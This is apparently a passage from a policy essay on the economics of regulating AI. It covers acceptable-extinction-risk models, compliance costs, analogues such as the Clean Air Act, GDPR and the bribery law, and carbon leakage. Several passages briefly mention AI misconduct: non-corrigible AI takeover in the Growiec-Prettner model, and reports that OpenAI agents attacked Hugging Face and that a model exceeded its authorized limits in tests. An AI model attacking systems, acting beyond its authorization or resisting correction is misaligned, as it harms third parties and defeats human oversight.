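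### Growth and longer lives as reasons to accept risk

The calculations so far have assumed that someone will build advanced AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks whether society should use it at all. In the paper's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. For an average American today it is worth about six, so the model implies that society should start using AI.

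As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, so eventually they should stop running the AI. How soon depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and at the same yearly risk society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not run the AI at all in either case.

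In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI, and a successful AI may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they directly offset the risk of death. Higher consumption compensates less for that risk when well-being has a ceiling. With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

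These percentages apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. A patient with an otherwise fatal disease may reasonably accept an operation with a 20 percent chance of death, but would still want the surgeon to sterilize the instruments. Similarly, a society that would accept a 20 percent risk from AI should still pay to lower it to 10 percent. The two Jones papers are therefore compatible, since the earlier one is an argument against banning AI permanently and gives no reason to skip precautions that preserve most of the benefits. Jones notes that delaying AI may be best while people can still make it safer.

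### A tolerance of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the path to catastrophe into steps. The AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over major decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, with probability p₄ the AI is "non-corrigible", meaning that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change. The probability of catastrophe is

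p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

They then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and by between 5 and 40 percent with one. They assume that very fast growth requires a takeover because human decision-makers would slow everything down. This assumption rules out the outcome most people would prefer, in which AI greatly speeds up growth while humans stay in charge.

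In one baseline case, with risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30 percent after a takeover and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts for each year that it lies in the future, so a patient planner has a low one. With growth still at 30 percent, the acceptable risk varies as follows:

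| Risk aversion | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Risk aversion matters far more than discounting. At a risk aversion of 1, patience makes the gamble more attractive because the planner gives more weight to the great wealth that fast growth eventually brings. At 1.5, well-being has a ceiling that ordinary growth will also approach eventually, so a very patient planner gains little from faster growth. Patience also makes a planner less willing to accept extinction in the future. If AI were certain to end humanity eventually, the planner in the baseline case would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the minimum is 613 years.

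With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent, Jones accepts a risk of 4.9 percent, but Growiec and Prettner accept only about 0.001 percent. Most of this gap comes from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner's results fit their formula only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum needed for survival. In the baseline case, this makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with the six years that Jones derives from American policy. With Jones's value, their formula gives an acceptable risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore weak evidence for how much risk society should tolerate.

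The estimates of how much consumption the planner would give up are less sensitive to this problem, because they are based on a risk aversion of 1, which implies that a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. Suppose a takeover brings a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. To remove both risks, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would give up about 25 percent.

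This is a price for eliminating the risk entirely, which no one can offer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but this follows only if more spending would lower the risk. They cite an estimate that organizations spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Even if spending had since grown a hundredfold, it would be less than 2 percent of the $310 billion that Jones gives as a minimum for the United States. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if the numbers are far off, unless safety work achieves almost nothing.

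### Lives lost by waiting

Delay can also kill people if AI would have cured their diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive, all of whom will eventually die without some great medical advance, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

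Suppose people have 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 400 with it. Launching it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90 percent. This threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed 400 years. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that an overall judgment would have to include factors he does not cover.

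His argument also allows some delay. In many of the cases he models, he favors moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, so about 0.25 percent would die during the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. If AI would otherwise have given all of them very long lives, the wait is worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.25 percentage points. That is a twentieth of a 5 percent risk, but two-thirds of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The calculation overstates the deaths the wait would cause, because no AI would cure every disease on its first day and doctors could keep using existing models in the meantime. But four such waits could postpone the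 benefits by a year.

The timing of a delay also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes more capable and safety researchers learn more during a pause. At the start, a month's pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12 percent. Moving the computers used for AI research to safety work more than doubles the benefit. By the sixteenth month, an ordinary pause does more harm than good, because people are already using a dangerous model and little later danger remains for the new knowledge to prevent. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that a pause isn't necessarily safe when the existing model is dangerous. Later pauses could be better than early ones if more capable models made safety research much more productive.

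### Waiting in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year or switch to a new one that improves faster. In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back.

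Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. After 20 such years, the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming has fallen from 20 percent to about 8 percent. A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster arrives now, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of what it would then lose. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first, and the most dangerous sectors switch last.

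If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. A technology that improves faster should therefore be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with capability, as when a system that writes better text also writes better disinformation. Second, with faster growth, more of the total benefit comes in the distant future, so a few years of delay give up a smaller share of it. The result holds over long periods and when the damage in a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. In the early years, faster improvement can instead justify faster adoption.

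The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, since nobody knows the true probability or damage. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans assumes nearly the opposite, that people learn about harm mainly through use. If he is right, society learns little by waiting without trials, and governments should allow limited use where mistakes are reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman propose something similar, a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely but keeps it out of high-risk sectors until a set date. They expect firms to adopt too quickly without such rules.

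### One planner and no rival

In all these models, a single planner decides for everyone. If the planner waits, nobody else builds the technology, and if the planner pays for safety, the whole world becomes safer. The models support premise 1, that AI can impose very large expected costs on other people. They have no bearing on premise 3, because they include no foreign company that could keep building the technology while domestic ones wait.

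Growiec and Prettner acknowledge in a footnote that even if the United States solved the problem of racing among its own companies, the solution would fail without cooperation from China and others. Gilson reports that Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which thinks the danger will come whether or not it slows down.

A country acting alone can remove only the risk that its own companies create. If American companies account for 0.6 percentage points of a 1 percent risk, even a perfect American rule leaves 0.4 points. The rule is then worth at most $60,000 to each American rather than $100,000, and less if foreign companies respond by taking more risks.

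## What regulation costs domestic firms and their country

A safety rule can cost a domestic AI company money. The company has to pay people to run tests and write reports. It may release a model later than planned, or lose customers to a foreign competitor that the rule does not bind. The rule may also discourage new companies from starting and lead existing ones to move abroad. A country usually loses less than its firms do, so the competitive cost C is usually smaller than the sum of these losses.

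### From the firm's loss to the country's

Suppose an American company sells a year's access to a model for $100. Providing the access takes $70 of computing and staff time, which leaves a profit of $30. The American customer values the access at $130, and so gains $30 as well. If a new rule drives the customer away, the loss to the United States depends on what the customer does next:

| Customer's next choice | Company's lost profit | Country's loss |
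|---|---|---|
| An equally good American model at the same price | $30 | $0 |
| A Chinese model worth $80 to the customer, for $60 | $30 | $40 |
| No model | $30 | $60 |

The customer who buys the Chinese model still gains $20 from it, so the country loses $40, made up of the American company's $30 profit and $10 of the customer's gain. If 60 of every 100 customers who leave the company switch to other American companies and 40 buy the Chinese model, the country loses an average of $16 per customer, although the company will report $100 in lost sales for each. This estimate assumes that the staff quickly find other work and the computers are quickly put to other uses, and it leaves out any strategic loss.

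Compliance spending is a cost to the country as well as the firm, because an engineer who spends a month writing safety reports cannot do other work that month. A fine, by contrast, only moves money from the company to the government.

Delaying a model's release for testing can cost much more than the tests themselves. If a new model would earn $10 billion in profit during the year before a better one replaces it, each day's delay costs the developer about $27 million, and a 90-day delay costs almost $2.5 billion. If the rule applies to every American developer, the replacement will also arrive later, so the developer will recover some of the lost profit unless a Chinese model replaces its model first. Chinese developers face delays too. Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that Baidu held back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security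 assessment.

There is little direct evidence on relocation by AI companies. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But these were stated intentions, and the organization that ran the survey attributed them to shortages of talent and capital. Moving a headquarters also does less damage to the home country than moving the engineers.

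### Testing as a share of a training run

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bases his cost estimate on two nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities, METR and Apollo Research. He puts their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes a company would spend $25 million because it has to pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent in total. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and tracking the location of chips, which safety advocates might ask for next. With these added costs, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could train one about 9.8 times as large.

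Every number in this calculation is an informal guess, and the allowance for delay is the least certain. One percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, which would pay for about nine days of delay in the earlier example. The estimate therefore applies to a law that requires tests and reports, but not to one that imposes a 90-day wait before release, a limit on compute or a pause. Alexander also excludes rules on how other organizations use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check yearly for discrimination if they use AI to make decisions. He thinks such laws could do more competitive damage because they discourage small organizations from using AI at all.

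The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reaches a similar result by pricing each task separately. It covers the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. For a model that is small by today's standards, it estimates €362,500 for five extra staff to run internal tests for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is 1.34 percent of the model's €61 million development cost. For GPT-4, the share falls to 0.22 percent of about €457 million, because testing costs rise much more slowly than training costs. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, calls its method back-of-the-envelope and does not estimate the cost of delay.

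The American state laws that Alexander had in mind require even less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations. For a model with a computing cost of $25 billion, a first fine could have reached $2.5 billion. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are small next to the $25 million that Alexander allows for testing. These laws may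 cost companies little partly because they change little of what companies do.

### Rules for everyone who uses AI

Cost estimates for the EU AI Act look much higher, mainly because most of them concern a different part of the law. Its "high-risk" rules cover uses such as grading students and apply to thousands of ordinary companies. In 2021, Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the law would also cut AI investment by almost 20 percent.

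Mueller's estimate used a compliance cost of 17 percent, from a study that the research institute CEPS did for the European Commission. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Spread over all AI investment, it comes to at most 1.7 percent. Mueller also counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, which CEPS puts at €193,000 to €330,000. He defended this in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), while Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites 17 percent as an upper estimate, without CEPS's conditions.

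The Commission's own estimate was €100 million to €500 million a year for the whole EU, plus about €100 million for verification. This assumed that technical standards telling companies how to comply would be ready, but they were late. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) used a survey of companies to estimate that costs would be 34 percent higher without standards, which would add €68 million to €204 million a year. But 40 percent of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34 percent only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57 percent, and the extra cost would be €113 million to €340 million a year.

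A mild duty can be expensive if it applies to enough companies. The AI Act required companies that use AI to make sure their staff understood the technology. The Commission estimated the extra cost at no more than €1,000 per company, but with about 222,750 companies affected, the total could reach €223 million a year.

Official estimates show the same contrast between broad and narrow rules. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects those for California's new privacy regulations, which could apply to about 52,000 businesses. Letting consumers opt out of automated decisions would take a business up to 360 hours of programming and cost $835 million statewide in the first year. A proposed federal rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000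 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Trade associations called that estimate far too low, but even ten times as many hours, at $200 an hour, would cost $10 million a year.

Rinehart argues that the official estimates for California are also too low, and puts the ten-year cost of the risk assessments alone at $4 billion to $7 billion. The official inputs do not support that range, since they give $207 million for the first year and at most $62 million each year after, or at most about $765 million over ten years. His other evidence comes from three chatbots that he asked to imagine themselves as compliance officers.

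### What clean air and privacy rules cost

Forecasts like these depend on who makes them, but economists have measured the costs of some older rules after they took effect. The Clean Air Act is a good case because it treated similar American factories differently. From the 1970s, polluting plants faced stricter rules if their county's air failed a federal standard. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson, 2012) compares plants under the stricter and looser rules, using nearly 1.2 million annual plant observations from 1972 to 1993.

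The stricter rules lowered total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, capital and materials, by an estimated 2.6 percent at polluting plants that stayed open. The estimated loss was 4.8 percent after correcting for price increases and for plants that had closed. This cost about $21 billion a year, or almost 9 percent of manufacturing profits. Productivity figures include goods such as steel and chemicals but not cleaner air, so they don't show whether the rules were worth their cost.

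An earlier paper by Greenstone found that counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with other counties. Some of the production probably moved to counties with looser rules. If factories moved from places like Los Angeles to Nevada, the country lost far fewer than 590,000 jobs, because Nevada gained jobs that Los Angeles lost. Opponents of regulation sometimes quote the 590,000 figure as the national loss.

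The broadest evidence on competition between countries comes from *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato. It covers studies of countries that adopted stricter environmental rules before their competitors did. Moving first had small negative effects on trade, employment, productivity and the location of factories in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers mattered much more.

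This is only partly reassuring for AI. Cement plants stay near their customers because cement is heavy, but a business can switch to a foreign AI model without moving anything. AI companies still depend on skilled staff, chips and electricity, which are harder to move than software. AI developers may therefore be more likely than manufacturers to lose sales to foreign competitors, even if they seldom relocate.

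The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is closer to AI in this respect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model implies that app use and the benefit to consumers fell by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that keeps out half of new apps will probably keep out some future successes.

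The law applied to any app offered to Europeans, including foreign ones, so the study measures lost products rather than sales lost to unregulated competitors. The law covered so much of the market that the study had no large group of unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes in the app store could have contributed to the losses. For AI, these results are a stronger warning about rules that cover every small developer than about rules for a few frontier companies.

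Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that such laws impose real costs but attributes most of Europe's technology gap with the United States to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and rigid labor markets. People often take the gap as proof that the laws are ruinous.

### Whether rules can pay for themselves

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis. Pollution is often wasted material, and a rule that forces a company to look for the waste may lead it to savings it had overlooked. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the company will also have a head start in selling its solution. Critics such as Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney asked why companies would need a law to find profitable savings.

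The evidence is much better for the hypothesis's claim that regulation leads to innovation than for its stronger claim that the benefits of this innovation cover the costs to regulated companies. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found strong evidence that environmental rules lead to more innovation in clean technology, but the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the costs. The Clean Air Act results also count against the stronger claim, except that productivity seemed to rise under the carbon monoxide rules, especially at oil refineries.

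Abiri is more optimistic. He cites a review of 58 studies linking environmental regulation with innovation, and attributes Tesla's rise to California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission cars. But more innovation does not imply lower costs. Other carmakers had to buy credits from Tesla to comply, so part of Tesla's gain came at their expense. The rule also covered foreign carmakers that sold cars in California, so it is weak evidence about the effects of regulating domestic firms while their foreign competitors are unregulated.

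For AI, Abiri's evidence includes IBM's own report that it cleared outside data for use in 58 percent less time after voluntarily adopting standards for recording where the data came from. This suggests that some good practices pay for themselves, but companies have a reason to adopt those without a law. The rules at issue here would mostly cost developers more than they gain, because the benefits go to other people. Developers may still recover some of the cost. For example, a test that stops an agent from attacking strangers' computers could also make it more reliable for customers.

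### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The closest historical test of a unilateral constraint is the American ban on foreign bribery. In 1977, after hundreds of American companies had admitted to questionable payments abroad, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned bribing foreign officials to win business. Foreign competitors faced no such ban, and companies in Germany and France could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

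American companies complained that they lost contracts because of the law. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed large companies, and about 30 percent of those doing business abroad said this had happened to them. The companies had an interest in saying so, and they may not have known why they lost a contract.

The economist James Hines looked for the loss in trade and investment data. In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), he compared American business in countries where bribery was common with American business elsewhere, before and after 1977. He examined direct investment, joint ventures, aircraft exports and the capital American companies used per worker. All four indicated an unusual decline in the more corrupt countries. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without reducing the importance of bribery in foreign business.

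Other researchers found no such loss. In a 1984 study, John Graham compared American export performance in corrupt and less corrupt countries and found no sign that the law had hurt exports. *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?* (Shang-Jin Wei, 2000) found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but no more than investors from other rich countries did. If the law had put Americans at a serious disadvantage, they should have avoided those countries more than the others did.

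The studies use different outcomes and comparison groups, so they do not directly contradict each other. Hines compares American companies with their own past, and other changes in corrupt countries after 1977 could have affected his results. Wei compares American investors with foreign ones, but only after the law had been in force for years. The government also brought few cases in the first decades, so we can learn little from these studies about the cost of a strictly enforced law.

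The competitive disadvantage gave American companies and their government a reason to want the same rule for everyone. In 1988, Congress asked the president to seek an agreement with other rich countries. The United States and other rich countries signed an anti-bribery convention through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1997, twenty years after the American law, but China has not joined it.

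Objections to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act continued even after other countries adopted similar rules. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day halt to new investigations under the law, arguing that excessive enforcement harmed American competitiveness and national security. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines, which give weight to whether the bribery harmed American companies. This history shows that a country can keep a unilateral rule for decades without obvious ruin and eventually persuade others to adopt it. But twenty years is a long time to wait for a similar agreement on AI, and a lead in AI might help a competitor build the next generation of AI in a way that winning an aircraft contract does not help it build the next generation of aircraft.

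### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies imposed something like a constraint on themselves. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of an updated version that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August and postponed its next training run.

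The companies gave up research time and perhaps some sales, but they kept selling their existing models and could use some of the idle computers for other work. If a shelved model would have earned $10 billion a year, each month without it cost up to about $830 million. But this model was likely to exceed its authority, so releasing it might have led to lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The net cost of the pause was the lost earnings minus whatever those problems would have cost, so the pause could even have saved the company money.

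Voluntary pauses do not show that mandatory ones would cost companies little. Companies chose when to stop and for how long, presumably when the danger looked high compared with the cost. A law would stop some companies at bad times and delay models that have no serious fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in August, which limited what either lost to the other. A few weeks are too short to show whether customers would switch to Chinese models during a longer halt.

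The pauses do not prove that a law is unnecessary either, because OpenAI stopped after an attack and could decide for itself when to resume.

### Who benefits from high and low estimates

Companies facing a new rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and foreign competition makes this easier because they can present their own losses as the nation's. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that warned SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates.

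Technology companies had already used the China argument against privacy and antitrust laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of these companies, describes a 2021 letter in which twelve former defense and intelligence officials made the same argument against antitrust bills. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organizations connected to or funded by large technology companies.

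None of this establishes the true cost of a rule. Supporters of regulation also have interests and sponsors. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is concerned with catastrophic risk and has close links to Anthropic. Official estimates can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a federal audit that found one agency had underestimated the cost of its paperwork by up to $270 million, while another had overestimated the time required by more than 12 million hours.

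Some companies may want regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek rules that keep newcomers out, which is one form of regulatory capture. Testing costs make this plausible, because a $25 million testing requirement would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $50 million one. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that even the most intensive requirements in the EU's draft code were mostly feasible for big companies.

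Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent just after the GDPR took effect. The market became about 17 percent more concentrated, largely because Google and Facebook, two of the companies that did the most tracking, increased their relative shares. The law may have limited tracking while strengthening both companies.

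David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic supports regulation, and it is one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply. But the rules it has supported mostly target the largest developers, including itself, and Alexander notes that the main state bills also apply only to the biggest companies. A law that exempts smaller companies can't do much to keep out a start-up, though it might discourage one from growing past the threshold. A testing rule without an exemption could cost the country more than the estimated compliance costs, which count only what existing companies spend and leave out any competitor that never starts.

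## Whether a rule at home moves the harm abroad

An American rule can make American AI companies safer and still leave the world no safer. Customers might switch to a Chinese model with weaker safeguards, or a company might move its training to a country without the rule. The leakage rate L is the extra harm from foreign activity that the rule causes, divided by the harm that the rule prevents at home, so

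net reduction = domestic reduction × (1 − L).

If the rule prevents 10 units of harm at home, the result for the world is:

| L | Change in harm from foreign activity | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −3 | 13 |
| 0.2 | +2 | 8 |
| 1 | +10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +15 | −5 |

In the last row, the world would have been better off without the rule. L excludes harm that would have happened abroad anyway. Whether it is right to build something dangerous because someone else will anyway is a separate, moral question.

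### Leakage above 1 and below 0

L can exceed 1 if activity moves to a producer who does more harm for the same amount of business. Suppose American companies do 100 units of business and cause 0.1 units of harm per unit, for a total of 10. A careless foreign competitor causes 0.3 units of harm per unit. If the United States bans the activity and half of it moves abroad, harm falls by 10 units at home and rises by 15 abroad, so L is 1.5.

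A safety rule has a very different effect from a ban, even with the same foreign competitor. Suppose the rule lowers the harm from each unit of American business from 0.1 to 0.02, and its extra cost drives 5 units of business abroad. Harm at home falls by 8.1 and harm abroad rises by 1.5, so L is about 0.19 and the net reduction in harm is 6.6. A careless foreign competitor is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose a ban than to oppose a safety rule that leaves most customers with American firms.

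L falls below 0 if foreign companies also become less harmful because of the rule. They might copy a precaution that the rule forced American companies to invent. They might also advance more slowly if they rely on American companies for ideas and for models to learn from.

### Evidence from carbon prices

Nobody has measured L for an AI rule, but economists have studied the same ratio for greenhouse gases. Since 2005, the European Union's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Competitors in most other countries faced no such cost, so factories might have moved out of Europe without any fall in global emissions.

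Economic models mostly predict modest carbon leakage. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without border charges on imports, the estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. Leakage was lower when more countries took part and higher when they made deeper cuts. A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found an average of 27 percent across 25 modelling studies, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent. Covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered the estimate by nearly 5 percentage points.

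A few economic models produce leakage above 100 percent, meaning that climate policy in rich countries raises global emissions. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports rates as high as 130 percent. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) attributes this to the assumptions that larger producers have lower costs, that companies act strategically, and that customers see all producers' goods as identical. It describes such high rates as unlikely in practice. The first two assumptions fit frontier AI better than they fit most manufacturing, because a few companies pay enormous fixed costs to develop each model and watch each other closely. The third fits only partly, since models differ in quality and some customers distrust Chinese suppliers.

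Studies of actual carbon prices have generally found less leakage than the models predicted. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which had to hold European permits. If the regulated companies had shifted production to escape the permits, the European share of their emissions would have fallen relative to that of the other companies. The study found no such shift between 2007 and 2014 and could rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe, possibly because they installed cleaner technology at all their sites, or because higher European costs raised their prices and reduced their sales everywhere.

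This method detects only movement within a company. It would miss a European steelmaker losing customers to an unrelated Chinese one, which is closer to what critics fear for AI. Other studies partly fill that gap. Colmer, Martin and colleagues found in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* that regulated manufacturers cut emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no sign that they outsourced production to unregulated companies or markets. Two OECD papers found leakage through trade. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* found that it offset around 13 percent of the domestic reductions in heavy industry. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* estimates a median leakage rate in manufacturing of about 3 percent and an average of 14 percent, with much higher rates in small open economies.

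Leakage may have been low because the policy was mild. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, points out in its *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026) that carbon prices were mostly low and that governments protected exposed industries, for example with free permits. Some recent studies find a greater risk of leakage at higher prices. The European results are therefore more relevant to a testing requirement that adds 1 percent to the cost of a training run than to a long halt.

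New investment moved more readily than existing production. When Chen and colleagues pooled studies of past policies, they found no significant effect on trade in goods, but they found that carbon markets pushed investment elsewhere, especially in industries with little heavy equipment. An AI company is similarly unlikely to abandon a data center it has just built, but it could put the next one in another country. A study of only the first year or two after an AI rule would miss this shift in investment.

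Bitcoin mining resembles AI more closely than steel does, because it also runs on specialized computers that owners can ship abroad. Every bitcoin is identical, so buyers have no reason to care where miners produced it. According to *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024), some bans increased total emissions, a real case of L above 1. This can happen when miners leave a place with clean electricity for one that burns more coal or gas.

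### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. If Europe emits 10 tons less and nobody else emits more, the atmosphere contains 10 tons less. But a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a catastrophe on its own, so the benefit of a rule at home also depends on how likely others are to build one.

When the risks are small and independent, eliminating one country's share lowers the total by almost that full amount. If American companies account for 0.6 points of a 1 percent risk, for example, eliminating their share leaves a risk of about 0.4 percent. But if American companies created a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and Chinese companies a 90 percent chance, the total would be 95 percent, and eliminating the American risk would lower it only to 90 percent. People who think that almost any company building superintelligence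 would cause a disaster should therefore expect a halt in one country to reduce the risk only slightly.

The risks may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the standard way of training AI produces uncontrollable systems above some level of capability. If American companies stop just below that level and Chinese companies reach it half a year later, the risk is still 1 percent but comes later. L is 0 here because the Chinese companies would have reached that level anyway, but H, the harm that the rule averts, shrinks. The delay is still valuable if researchers use it to find the fault and the Chinese companies adopt the fix.

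### What can leave the country

Some parts of the AI industry can move almost instantly, while others take years. The rough timescales are:

| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model | Hours | None after its release |
| Customers | Days to months | Adapting software, distrust of the supplier |
| A training run | Weeks to months | Finding enough advanced chips abroad |
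| Researchers | Months to years | Visas, family, pay |
| A large data center | A year or more | Electricity, construction, chips |

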